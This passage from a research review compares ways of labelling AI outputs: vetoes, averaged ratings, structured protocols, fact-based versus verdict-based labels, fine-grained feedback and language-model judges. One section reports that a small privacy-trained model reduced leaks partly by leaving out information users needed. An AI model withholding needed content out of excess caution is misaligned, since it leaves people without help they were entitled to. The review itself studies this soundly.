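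A veto also makes the label sensitive to a single mistake by the rater. Suppose an answer deserves to pass five mandatory items, and a rater wrongly fails each one 5% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the rater will give a score of 0 to about 23% of such answers. Applying the veto only when a second rater independently fails the same item would reduce this to about 1%, but some real failures would then escape the veto.

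The wording of the mandatory item also affects how consistently raters apply it. If the item covers any "serious" harm, raters have to judge seriousness, which people often do inconsistently, as the translation studies showed for major and minor errors. Ruth and Daniel would probably agree more often on whether an answer says that overnight rice is safe to eat. But the people writing the item can be that specific only if they know about the danger in advance.

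### Why averages agree more than single judgements

Averaging can make raters agree more even if they judge each item as inconsistently as before. Suppose a rater has an 80% chance of saying yes to each item. If a yes counts as 100 points and a no as 0, one judgement has a standard deviation of 40 points, because √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. The average of 20 independent judgements has a standard deviation of about 9 points (40/√20).

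A rater's judgements usually aren't independent, since someone who skims one claim may skim the next. If every pair of judgements has a correlation of r, then

spread of the average = s × √([1 + (n − 1) × r] / n)

where s is the spread of a single judgement and n is the number of judgements. With r = 0.3 and n = 20, the spread falls from 40 points only to about 23. Adding more items then barely helps, because the spread would still be about 22 points with a thousand of them.

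Scores can have a small spread even when raters can't tell good outputs from bad ones. Raters who said yes at random to 80% of items would give every output a score near 80. Averaging helps when outputs really differ. Suppose a rater has a 90% chance of saying yes to each claim in answer A and a 60% chance for each claim in answer B. With one claim from each answer, A comes out ahead 36% of the time, B 6% of the time, and they tie otherwise. With 20 independent judgements of each, A comes out ahead about 98% of the time, so two raters will nearly always agree on the order.

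In the study by Krishna and colleagues, raters' scores for a summary had a spread of 7 to 9 points when they judged it clause by clause, compared with 12 to 19 when they rated it as a whole. The smaller spread is not evidence that raters judged more carefully, because combining many judgements into one score can narrow the spread by itself. A 200-word summary might have about 20 clauses, and 20 random, independent judgements would produce a spread of about 9 points.

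Averaging may also explain part of the result in *Comparing holistic and disaggregated ratings in the evaluation of scientific presentations* (Arkes, Shaffer and Dawes, 2006). People rated conference talks with either one overall score or a separate score for each of five criteria. The separate scores had higher inter-rater reliability in four of six sessions, and three of those differences were statistically significant. In a second experiment, with posters, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a single rating and several smaller ones, but it tested people's presentations rather than AI outputs. Higher reliability also doesn't mean the scores were more accurate.

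### Five quick ratings or one structured pass

A project can also average over raters instead of items. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates how reliable the average would be:

reliability of k ratings = k × ρ / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

Here, ρ is the reliability of one rating, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between outputs. It equals the expected correlation between two raters' scores. The formula assumes that raters are interchangeable and make independent errors.

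Finch and colleagues' times allow a comparison at equal cost. A structured pass over a chatbot conversation with their final behaviour labels took 15.2 minutes, against 14 minutes for five direct ratings at 2.8 minutes each. If one direct rating has a reliability of 0.3, the average of five has a reliability of

5 × 0.3 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 1.5 / 2.2 ≈ 0.68

One structured pass would need a reliability above 0.68 to be the better buy on this measure. The 0.3 is an assumption, not a measurement, and the threshold depends heavily on it:

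| Assumed reliability of one direct rating | Average of five ratings (14 minutes) | Average of nine ratings (25.2 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

The figure of nine ratings is based on the full set of 16 behaviour labels, which took 25.6 minutes. If anything, the table understates how much longer the structured pass takes, because the 2.8 minutes covered eight scores. A rater who gave only one score would probably finish sooner, although reading the conversation would still take most of the time.

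Adding raters does not remove a bias they share, and a majority vote can make a common mistake more likely. Suppose each rater has a 30% chance of noticing that the claim about overnight rice is false. A majority of five independent raters would notice only about 16% of the time. A single rater who has to look the claim up might catch the error nearly every time.

The better use of a budget therefore depends on the kind of error. Extra ratings are good value if raters differ mainly in strictness or attention, but a structured pass is worth more if most people would make the same mistake and one of the steps would expose it. Developers can also use a structured pass to see what to fix, which they can't do with an average of five scores.

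### The case for a formula

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reviewed studies that compared how well people's overall judgements and simple formulas predicted an outcome from the same information. The formulas converted each factor to a common scale, such as the number of standard deviations from its average, and added the results. Without that conversion, a test score in the hundreds would count for far more than a grade average between 3 and 4.

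The table shows how closely the predictions correlated with the outcomes.

| What the predictions were about | People | Equal weights | Weights fitted to other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient had neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades, with students in Illinois as judges | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades, with students in Oregon as judges | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
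| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | Not reported |

Equal weights beat the average human judge in all five cases. Even random weights did at least as well as people on average, as long as each factor counted in the right direction. The result for faculty ratings is weaker evidence, because the human judgement figure covers only 23 of the 111 students.

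Equal weights also beat fitted weights in three of the four cases where both figures are available. Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance, so Dawes recommends having at least 15 or 20 observations per factor before relying on them. He also explains why the exact weights often matter little. If two factors are unrelated, a score that counts the first twice as much as the second still has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that counts the second twice as much as the first. This may be why Qian and colleagues got such similar results from the weighting schemes they compared.

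Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing what to look for and recording it, but bad at combining what they have recorded. He cites Einhorn (1972), in which doctors recorded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the disease's overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a statistical model based on the features the doctors had recorded did.

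A formula can also separate questions of fact from questions of value. Dawes describes a dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should use. Hammond and Adelman asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet for stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders. Policymakers could not agree on how much each quality should count, so the researchers weighted them equally and found a bullet that all sides accepted. In a labelling project, Ruth and Daniel could check the claims while the project's owner decides how heavily to weight safety.

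Two differences limit how far these studies apply to AI outputs. Dawes could compare predictions with later grades or diagnoses, but nobody can observe the true overall quality of a chatbot's answer. Adding up scores also works best when each factor is good or bad regardless of the others. Clear writing usually improves an answer, but it can make dangerous advice more persuasive. An equally weighted average would raise the rice answer's score for clarity, even though that clarity might make harm more likely.

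People often prefer giving one overall rating to giving several separate ones. In *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010) had people judge colleges and job applicants both ways. Totals of the separate ratings matched people's choices between pairs more closely than overall ratings did when there were 10 options, but not when there were 60. Participants in all three experiments still preferred overall ratings. The researchers suggest that an overall rating makes it easier for people to include factors that appeal to them but should not count.

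### Judging the whole after the steps

A project can keep the overall judgement but make raters wait until they have finished the separate ones. This is the idea behind the mediating assessments protocol, which Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony (2019), in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, propose for decisions such as buying a company. It has three parts:

- The decision-makers choose a handful of key qualities in advance.
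- They assess each quality separately from the facts, without letting one assessment influence another.
- They discuss the decision as a whole only when all the assessments are complete, unless they find something that rules the option out.

Each assessment covers only how strongly the evidence counts for or against the deal. The board considers the importance of each topic only at the end. Kahneman and colleagues advise against fixed weights because executives dislike them and because the qualities may interact. They recommend assessing any make-or-break quality first, which resembles a veto.

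Their main evidence comes from interviews that Kahneman redesigned for the Israeli Army in 1956. Interviewers had been giving recruits an overall rating that predicted their later performance poorly. Kahneman had them rate six qualities separately, such as punctuality and sociability. The average of the six predicted performance better than the old rating. The interviewers then gave an intuitive rating, which was also useful, and the best predictions came from combining it with the average.

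This is good evidence for delaying the overall judgement, but not for relying on that judgement alone, since the best results also used the formula. The article doesn't say how large the improvement was. Evidence for the protocol in business is weaker. Members of a venture capital firm said it had saved time and led to better decisions in several cases, but Kahneman and colleagues accept that measuring its effects will take years.

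The doctors in Einhorn's study also gave their overall rating after recording the separate features, yet that rating predicted nothing. One possible explanation is that the army interviewers could consider things the six qualities left out, while the doctors were trying to combine information they had already recorded. An overall judgement may therefore help most when the list of items is incomplete. This fits the translation studies, in which raters' final scores under Error Span Annotation tracked the reference better than scores calculated by formula from the errors they had marked.

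*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared formulas with overall verdicts on research proposals written by AI models. A language-model judge first chose the better of two proposals without scoring their separate qualities. For 90 pairs, each judged in both orders, a more structured version also scored five qualities: grounding in earlier papers, a specific hypothesis, a small and feasible test, a decisive measurement, and falsifiability (a clear statement of what result would prove the idea wrong).

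| How the structured version picked a winner | Agreement with the original overall verdict |
|---|---|
| The judge named a winner after scoring the qualities | 152 of 180 (84.4%) |
| Equal-weight sum of all five scores | 145 of 180 (80.6%) |
| Top three qualities only | 170 of 180 (94.4%) |

The gap between the delayed verdict and the sum is only seven judgements, so it could easily be due to chance. The high figure for three qualities suggests that the original verdict depended mostly on a few of them. But Wang and colleagues don't say how they chose the three. If they picked the ones that best matched the verdict, the 94.4% is too high.

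The test measured agreement with the overall verdict, not accuracy, so the sum may have been right in some of the cases where the two differed. People could not easily settle those cases either, since three computer science students who chose between proposals in a separate part of the study agreed little with each other (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.238).

### Fatigue, drop-out and shorter protocols

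A long protocol is more likely to tire raters. They may start to skim, copy earlier reasons or answer yes by default, and the team may mistake the resulting uniformity for agreement. In an early pilot by Finch and colleagues, raters complained that they had too many labels to keep track of. Wang and colleagues limited their human raters to 10 minutes per case and told them to report lower confidence rather than go over. This limits the time spent, but hard cases then get less careful answers. The team can check for fatigue by varying the order of the outputs and repeating some early ones near the end of a session.

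Drop-out also raises the cost. If one rater in ten abandons a 15.2-minute pass halfway through and the project pays for the time, each completed pass takes about 16 minutes of paid time. The effect on the labels may matter more. Raters are probably most likely to give up on long or confusing outputs, so a dataset of completed passes may contain too few of them. Saving partial work and recording which outputs people abandoned would at least reveal this shortage.

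Removing items is the simplest way to reduce the work, but a project shouldn't remove one just because nearly every output passes it. In Wang and colleagues' study, the falsifiability scores differed between the two proposals in only 33 of 180 judgements. But when they deliberately damaged that part of a proposal, the judge preferred the undamaged version in all 40 comparisons, so such an item could still serve as a veto.

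Having each rater judge a random half of the items saves time but reduces precision. If errors are independent, halving the number of items increases the spread by about 41%, slightly more than Krishna and colleagues found for clauses. Any item that can fail an answer on its own should always be in the sample.

If a project uses vetoes, raters can judge the mandatory items first and stop when an answer fails one. If the mandatory items take 3 minutes of a 15-minute pass and 30% of answers fail them, the average time falls to 11.4 minutes. But with early stopping, the developer learns only one reason for each failure, which is enough for rejecting answers but less useful for improving the chatbot.

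A project can also save the full protocol for disputed outputs. Based on the times from Finch and colleagues, a structured pass on each of 1,000 conversations would take about 253 hours. If two people instead rate every conversation directly, and a third does a structured pass on the 20% where the ratings differ sharply, the total falls to 144 hours. Sending a random 5% of the other conversations through the full protocol, to catch mistakes that both raters made, would add about 10 hours.

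## Whether labels that agree more are also better labels

More raters and more steps can both make labels more consistent, but consistent labels can still be wrong. Agreement does limit how good a label can be. If raters are interchangeable, one rater's scores can't correlate with the quality the project cares about by more than

maximum validity = √ρ

where ρ is again the reliability of one rating. If ρ is 0.3, the ceiling is about 0.55, and raising ρ to 0.8 lifts it to about 0.89. But raters may stay far below the ceiling. Two people who score every answer by its length will agree almost perfectly, and their scores will reveal little about anything else.

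### How agreement can rise while validity falls

Raters can agree on a wrong label because their instructions contain a mistake. Suppose the guidelines for checking travel advice say that visitors to a country need a visa, but the country dropped that requirement last year. Without the guidelines, 70% of raters would have looked up the current rule and marked an answer saying that no visa is needed as true. Every rater now follows the guidelines and marks it as false. Agreement between two raters rises from 58% to 100%, while accuracy falls from 70% to zero.

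Easy items can also keep average agreement high when an important item is unreliable or missing. Suppose a protocol has nine items on layout and spelling, with 98% agreement on each, and one on whether the advice is safe, with 60% agreement. Average agreement is about 94%. If the team deletes the safety item because it is the least reliable, the average rises to 98%, but the protocol no longer measures safety.

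Finally, a protocol can rule out legitimate disagreement. Some bereaved people would welcome a condolence message that mentions God, and others would find it intrusive. If the guidelines say that religious language is always inappropriate, raters will agree, but the developer won't learn that users are divided.

Filtering can hide such differences after raters have finished. Wang and colleagues removed 10% of the pairs from HelpSteer2-Preference because raters' preferences were too far apart, and 22% because the overall preference was zero. Their motive was reasonable, since uncertain labels can add noise to training, but raters may have had good reasons to disagree on some of those pairs.

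### Testing labels without relying on agreement

A project can check its labels against something other than a second rater in at least five ways.

| Test | What a good result shows | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Known correct answers | Raters get questions with settled answers right | Whether they judge well when no answer is settled |
| Planted errors | Raters notice the kind of error the team planted | Whether they notice natural errors, which may be subtler |
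| Expert verdicts | Labels match the judgement of people with more knowledge or time | Whether the experts are right, or want what users want |
| Users' own judgements | Labels capture what users noticed and cared about | Whether the output had faults that users missed |
| Models trained on the labels | The labels contain information that is useful for training | Which feature of the labelling helped |

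Test items with known answers work best when raters can't recognise them. Planted errors need sound outputs alongside them, because a rater who marks everything as faulty will catch every planted error. The result can also depend on whether the team counts marked errors or lowered scores. Kocmi and colleagues' raters often left planted errors in translations unmarked but usually still lowered the score.

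Users can miss what a structured protocol is designed to find. Finch and colleagues' behaviour labels predicted several of the scores that chatbot users gave, but the labels for factual accuracy were poor predictors. A team that kept only the labels that predict users' scores might drop fact-checking.

Expert verdicts can show that labels are better than the agreement between individual raters suggests. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 judgements from 599 people on actions that AI agents might take for a user, such as sending a message. Each rater saw two possible actions and said whether each one leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something the task needed. They also chose the better action and explained why.

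Raters agreed about leaks on 78.4% of responses and about omissions on 75.8%, but kappa was 0.558 for leaks and only 0.120 for omissions. Tamber and colleagues attribute the low kappa largely to how rarely raters marked an omission (16.5% of responses). But raters also often disagreed about which responses had omissions. The figures imply that just one rater in a pair marked an omission on 24% of responses, and that both did on only about 4%, compared with nearly 3% expected by chance.

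The researchers also labelled 30 of the pairs (60 responses) themselves. The raters' majority verdict matched the researchers' labels with a kappa of 0.62 for leaks and 0.39 for omissions. Combining several people's answers probably cancelled out some individual errors. Both figures are imprecise because the sample is small, and other experts might have labelled the responses differently.

Combining answers would not have fixed every problem with the omission labels. Raters couldn't see the emails, documents and memories the agent had used, so they mostly noticed an omission when the other response contained the missing detail. If both responses left out the same detail, extra raters would probably have missed the omission too.

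The most practical way to test labels is to train a model on them, but the result depends on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on the difficult chat questions in RewardBench. Their model scored within 2.2 percentage points of Skywork's on the three sets of questions for which people had supplied the correct answers, but 10.8 to 19.2 points lower on the three sets that used GPT-4's judgements. They suspect that Skywork's model was trained on GPT-4's labels. A high score may therefore mean that a model's judgements resemble those of the people or model that supplied the benchmark's answers.

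### The missing trial

We found no trial that compared the full sequence of facts, impact and reasons with a single score on the same AI outputs. Such a trial would need one group of raters for each method, plus a third group that gave as many single scores as the full sequence's budget could buy. Otherwise, a better result for the full sequence might only reflect the extra time raters spent. The trial would also need planted errors or independent expert verdicts, because the sequence could raise agreement without making the labels more accurate.

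### Asking for facts or asking for a verdict

A project that uses a structured protocol can ask raters only for facts and apply a rule itself to reach the label, as happens when one failed item caps the label. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking people for the verdict, in a large experiment on material that was not AI output.

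The researchers used photographs of clothing, meals and dogs, and comments from online forums, with 2,000 items of each kind. They wrote a simple code for each kind. For example, an outfit broke the dress code if it showed a lot of skin, had text or pictures on it, or included short shorts or a short skirt. One group of crowdworkers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the code, and the researchers counted a yes to any of them as a violation. Another group read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their verdict. Twenty people judged each item under each method.

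The fact questions produced more violations than the other method, although the two should logically give the same labels. The share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was on average 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments. The two methods gave significantly different labels for 3.5% of the comments and 37.8% of the meals, with dogs and clothing in between. Among meals whose features people disagreed about, 63% got significantly different labels.

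The rule may explain part of the gap. Someone who wrongly marks each of the three features as present 10% of the time, independently, will end up labelling 27% of acceptable items as violations, because one wrong mark is enough. People who were asked for a verdict also marked 11 of the 12 features less often. This suggests that they judged the features more leniently, but they marked the features after giving their verdict, so anyone who had just said there was no violation had a reason to leave all three unmarked.

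Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. The gap remained when they told the first group what the judgement was for, such as whether clothes were suitable for an office or school. In a smaller sample, people's verdicts did not differ significantly whether they gave them before or after judging the features. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about who should apply the rule than about the order of the steps. If Ruth checks the facts and then gives her own verdict, she may still be more lenient than a formula that uses her answers.

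The effect also appeared in models trained on the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested how well the classifiers predicted people's direct verdicts on new items. Those trained on facts were less accurate and wrongly reported more violations than those trained on direct verdicts. The average loss of accuracy was as large as the loss from adding 20% to 40% label noise or removing 50% to 95% of the data. For the comments, switching to direct verdicts improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% from switching to a larger model.

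These tests treated the direct verdicts as correct, so a model trained on direct verdicts had an advantage. Balagopalan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that an automated system is supposed to reproduce people's judgements. But a school that wants its dress code applied literally might prefer the labels based on facts. The researchers leave open whether it is better to settle the facts first or to give a verdict and then justify it.

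The gap may also differ for AI outputs. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people gave borderline cases the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict could harm someone. Rejecting a chatbot's answer doesn't accuse anyone, so raters may have less reason to be lenient. They could still forgive a small error in an answer they found useful, and then applying a fixed rule would again give a harsher result than their own verdict.

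### What models learn from detailed labels

Detailed labels could improve training by giving the model more information, such as which sentence in a long answer is false. They may also be more consistent, because the questions are easier to answer. Most experiments change both the information in the labels and their consistency at once.

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is an influential early comparison. It used T5-large, a model that is tiny by current standards, to answer factual questions from supplied passages. For the detailed labels, workers marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, marked claims that the passages didn't support, and noted missing information. Workers from the same group also compared four answers to each question in pairs, without marking errors. Each task took about six minutes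 per question.

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each kind of error, and a single reward model on overall preferences. People then judged 200 answers from each system. The system trained on detailed labels made fewer relevance and factual errors. Its answers were more complete in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%. For overall quality, people preferred it in 30.5% of comparisons, preferred the other system in 24.5%, and called the rest ties. The difference in overall quality is only about 12 answers, so it could be due to chance.

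Workers agreed more on each kind of error than on which answer was better, although they often marked different boundaries for the same error. The reward model for completeness picked the more complete of two answers 70.9% of the time, while the one for overall preferences picked the preferred answer 57.2% of the time. More consistent labels may therefore have contributed to the better training results. But the detailed labels also contained more information, and the system received rewards for individual sentences rather than only for whole answers, so these differences could also explain the improvement.

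Another experiment in the same paper isolates the effect of knowing where a problem is. Wu and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-2 to write less toxic text, using the same automatic toxicity detector for both. One version got a single reward for the whole text, while the other got a reward after each sentence, based on how much that sentence had changed the toxicity. The average toxicity score fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with the sentence rewards. No new human labels were involved, so better agreement between raters can't explain the difference, and the information about location seems to have helped by itself.

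A more recent experiment suggests that detailed labels can help even when raters hardly agree on the details. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had people highlight passages they liked and disliked in answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and select reasons from a list. The raters also said which of two answers they preferred. On 100 items that all four raters judged, agreement on preferences was moderate (Fleiss' kappa 0.47), but agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible.

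CH-Wang and colleagues then had the model rewrite its answers, fixing one disliked passage at a time. They trained it to prefer each revised version to the one before, and compared the result with a model trained on ordinary preferences. Four people judged answers to 40 new prompts from these and other versions of the model. The version trained on revisions got an Elo score of 1,634, against 1,465 for the one trained on preferences, which implies that it would win about 73% of comparisons between the two. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is wide, from 4 to 247 points, but an automatic judge also clearly favoured the revisions.

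The model scored 1,620 when the researchers cut the number of revisions to match the other methods, so the advantage did not come from having more training pairs. Marking passages took little extra time. Raters spent 455 seconds on a pair of answers with the full protocol and 419 seconds when they only chose the better one.

The raters could have low agreement without rejecting one another's criticisms, because nobody had asked them to mark every fault. One might object to the opening and another to the conclusion, and both could be right. But the model might also have improved its answers if the researchers had simply told it to revise them. They didn't test this, so the experiment doesn't show how much the human marks contributed.

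The HelpSteer2-Preference data allow a cleaner test of whether extra detail in a label helps, because researchers can train on more or less of what the same raters recorded. The reward model trained on preferences alone nearly matched the one trained on ratings, but only when Wang and colleagues gave more weight to pairs with a stronger preference. With that weighting it scored 92.7 on RewardBench, compared with 91.5 when they used only the direction of each preference or used the strength in a different way. Extra detail in a label therefore helps only if the training method uses it well.

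Written justifications were less useful. Wang and colleagues trained one model to write a justification and then name the better response, using up to three human justifications per pair, and another to name only the better response. The first scored 88.1 and the second 90.0. The model that wrote justifications did better on difficult chat questions (82.2 against 80.0) but worse on reasoning tasks (84.9 against 90.9). They note that their data were closest to the difficult chat questions, and that more structured justifications might give a different result.

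Tamber and colleagues used written reasons without training a reward model to produce them. They trained small models to handle private information, using rewards from one of two sources. The first was a reward model trained on raters' preferences and leak labels. The second was a language model without that training, which was given what raters had written about two earlier responses to the same task, including their labels for omissions. The table shows the results for one of the small models, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B.

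| Source of the reward | Responses with leaks | Responses with omissions | Responses with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Reward model trained on preferences and leak labels | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| Language model shown the raters' labels and reasons | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

The model trained with the first reward protected privacy partly by leaving out things the user needed. Tamber and colleagues had reasonably excluded the omission labels from that reward model's training because there were too few to learn from reliably, but this removed the main check on excessive caution. Training with the second reward cut leaks almost as much without increasing omissions.

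Both rewards drew on the same human judgements, so the difference isn't due to more consistent raters. It could come from the omission labels, the written reasons, or the comments on the specific task. Language models that could see human labels also did the final scoring, which may have favoured the second method because that method worked similarly.

Developers may be able to get detailed rewards without detailed labels. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trains a reward model to score each token (a word or part of a word) using only judgements of whole responses. The paper reports that this model is more accurate than others that learn detailed scores from overall labels, but that comparison doesn't show that such scores can replace detailed human labels.

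None of these experiments made raters more consistent while keeping the information in their labels the same. A team could do this by having people label some outputs, training them to apply the same standard, and then having them answer the same questions about those outputs again. If a model trained on the second set of labels performed better than one trained on the first, consistency would be a likely cause, although the training might also have made the labels more accurate.

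### Whether to remove disagreement

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguish guidelines under which all raters apply one view from guidelines under which they give their own. A social media company might want every rater to follow its definition of hate speech, in which case disagreement suggests that some raters failed to apply it. For a researcher who wants to know how people's definitions differ, disagreement is part of the result.

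Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, argue that current datasets give raters too much unexamined freedom. They measured this freedom using 21 principles for chatbots, such as being helpful, rejecting cruelty and protecting free speech. GPT-4o judged which of two responses each principle favoured, if either. The pairs of responses came from the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and from PKU-SafeRLHF, two public datasets of human preferences.

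The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of the pairs, where a rater has to decide which principle matters more. In HH-RLHF, raters usually put principles against conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ahead of principles on helpfulness, obedience and free speech, though no principle always came first.

In other cases, at least one principle favoured a response and none favoured the alternative, yet raters chose the alternative 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF and 14.4% of the time for general preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. If nobody records why raters made them, a developer can't tell what values a model is learning.

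A rater's choice may be reasonable even if it doesn't match this list. Neither dataset provides a full list of the principles behind its labels, and Anthropic, which made HH-RLHF, largely let workers use their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful. The test also has a low threshold for consensus. If one minor principle favours a response and the other 20 are neutral, a rater's preference for the alternative counts as arbitrary.

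GPT-4o's judgements could also be wrong. Its own overall preferences went against the consensus in less than 1% of cases, because it was mostly agreeing with itself. On HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus 9.3% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 15.6%. Some of the human disagreement with the consensus may therefore reflect how GPT-4o interpreted the principles. But people disagreed with it considerably more often than either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3 did, so the concern about unexplained choices remains.

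CH-Wang and colleagues treat the variation in what their raters marked as a sign of the range of human preferences that a model should accommodate. This makes sense for a task in which people point out different faults, but some disagreement comes only from inattention or indecision, and preserving it wouldn't represent anyone's values.

The study of ratings and preferences by Dsouza and Kovatchev gives some reason to doubt that disagreement is always stable. Two students' disagreement about an item when rating correlated only weakly (0.2) with their disagreement about it when comparing, and the sets of items with sharp disagreement in each task had an overlap score of just 0.25 out of 1. If lasting differences in values had caused most of the disagreement, more of the same items should have been contentious in both tasks. But rating and comparing may be different enough to bring out different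 disagreements.

A project can check whether raters really disagree by asking them the same question again some weeks later. If Ruth still rates the harm from overnight rice as moderate and Daniel still rates it as serious, they probably have a real difference of opinion. If each changes their answer about half the time, there is little real disagreement to preserve in the labels.

Buyl and colleagues accept that no list of principles can settle every case, so they don't want to eliminate discretion. They call for datasets that document raters' choices and reasons, which someone who wants to preserve disagreement could also support. The remaining dispute is whether, when people's values conflict, raters should decide through their individual labels or the developer should decide through the guidelines.

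Training can take disagreement among raters into account. Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model on the share of raters who thought a response leaked information and on the average strength of the raters' preferences. But an agent about to email a colleague must either mention the user's illness or leave it out. If a third of raters object to mentioning it, someone still has to decide whether that is enough to stop the agent.

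## Models as raters and as helpers of human raters

A language model can rate outputs with either approach if a project turns the rater's instructions into a prompt. For a direct scale rating, one prompt contains the user's request, the chatbot's answer and a description of the scale, and the model replies with a number. For a structured protocol, the project typically sends a separate prompt for each item and uses software to combine the replies.

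*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) used a single prompt that asked for a score from 0 to 100, listed what to consider (such as correctness and clarity) and described each fifth of the scale. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) split the rating into steps. A model first wrote three to seven yes-or-no questions about each quality being measured. A judge model then answered each question in a separate prompt, giving a short quotation from the response as evidence and a sentence or two of reasoning. Software converted the share of questions passed into a score from 1 to 5.

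When asked whether the leftover-rice answer warns against eating rice left out overnight, the judge should reply "no" and quote the sentence that calls such rice safe. Software can check that the quotation appears in the answer, but not that it supports the reply. The same is true of excerpts copied by people.

The order of the parts matters because a language model writes its reply in sequence. In the format Ji and colleagues used, the yes or no comes before the quotation and the reasoning, so neither can affect the verdict unless the model also reasons before replying. A project can instead ask for the quotation and reasoning first, just as it can ask a human rater to find the evidence before giving a verdict.

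Unlike human raters, a model doesn't get tired, and it applies the same prompt to the last of 10,000 answers as to the first, as long as nobody changes the version. But models share other weaknesses with human raters. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which model judges favoured longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers they had written themselves.

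Models also make it cheap to rate the same answer many times, but one model is likely to miss the same error every time, whereas ten people may notice different things.

### Consistent scores that don't match people's

Tiwari's experiment used 300 answers to questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. The answers came from a version of GPT-2, a very small and old language model. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100. Two small models that users can run on their own computers scored each answer three times with the same prompt.

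| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from people's average score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average amount above people's average score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA's scores were more consistent than the other model's but less accurate. By the formula for maximum validity, almost perfectly repeatable scores could have a correlation of nearly 1 with true quality, but both models' scores had a correlation of only about 0.3 with people's scores. Much of LLaMA's error came from scoring too high. A project could subtract 23 points from every score to correct for this, but that would not improve the correlation.

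The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.531 with each other, higher than either judge's correlation with people's scores. A team that checked only the agreement between models would therefore have overestimated the scores' quality. Accuracy also depended on the subject. On mathematics, the correlation with people's scores was 0.506 for Qwen and 0.026 for LLaMA.

The human scores had an average correlation of 0.967 between any two people. People rarely agree this closely about whole responses, though GPT-2's worst answers may have been easy to recognise. Both judges are also weak by current standards. The experiment is good evidence that consistency can mislead, but not that newer judges are this inaccurate.

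### One overall prompt against separate criteria

Dev and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, gave the same models both kinds of prompt and compared the results with expert scores. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" version of each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. With a single prompt, the judge read the whole rubric and returned one score. The researchers split the work in two ways, depending on the material:

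- For biology answers and records of AI agents ordering DNA, the judge marked one listed item per prompt, and software added up the marks.
- For school essays and chatbots' replies to harmful requests, another model broke the rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm set their weights.

The table shows the average distance from the human score as a percentage of the scale, averaged here over the five judges.

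| Material | One prompt | Separate criteria | Judges that did better with one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235 school essays | 12.9% | 15.6% | 5 of 5 |
| 596 replies to harmful requests | 11.9% | 25.7% | 5 of 5 |
| 48 biology answers | 16.8% | 14.6% | 2 of 5 |
| 70 records of agents ordering DNA | 5.8% | 9.2% | 5 of 5 |

The single prompt had the lower error in 17 of the 20 comparisons. All three exceptions involved smaller models marking the biology answers, some of which had up to 22 items to check. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have difficulty applying many criteria at once, although most of the differences on the biology answers could be due to chance.

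This comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting a rating into parts. For the essays and harmful requests, a model wrote the smaller criteria, and model-written rubrics misled judges badly in RubricBench. The algorithm set the weights using 85 artificial examples, which may not have resembled the real material. The experts had also scored the essays on one overall scale, so with the single prompt the judge answered the same question as the experts.

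For the harmful requests, the human score was the sum of three people's labels of 0 or 1, so it was 0 or 3 when all three agreed. A weighted sum of several criteria can easily fall between those two values, which adds to the measured error even if the judge's score is closer to the end the people chose.

More detailed instructions did not reliably help either. Dev and colleagues had a model rewrite each rubric with clearer rules and examples. On the harmful requests, errors were 44% to 52% with the rewritten rubrics and 10% to 15% with the originals.

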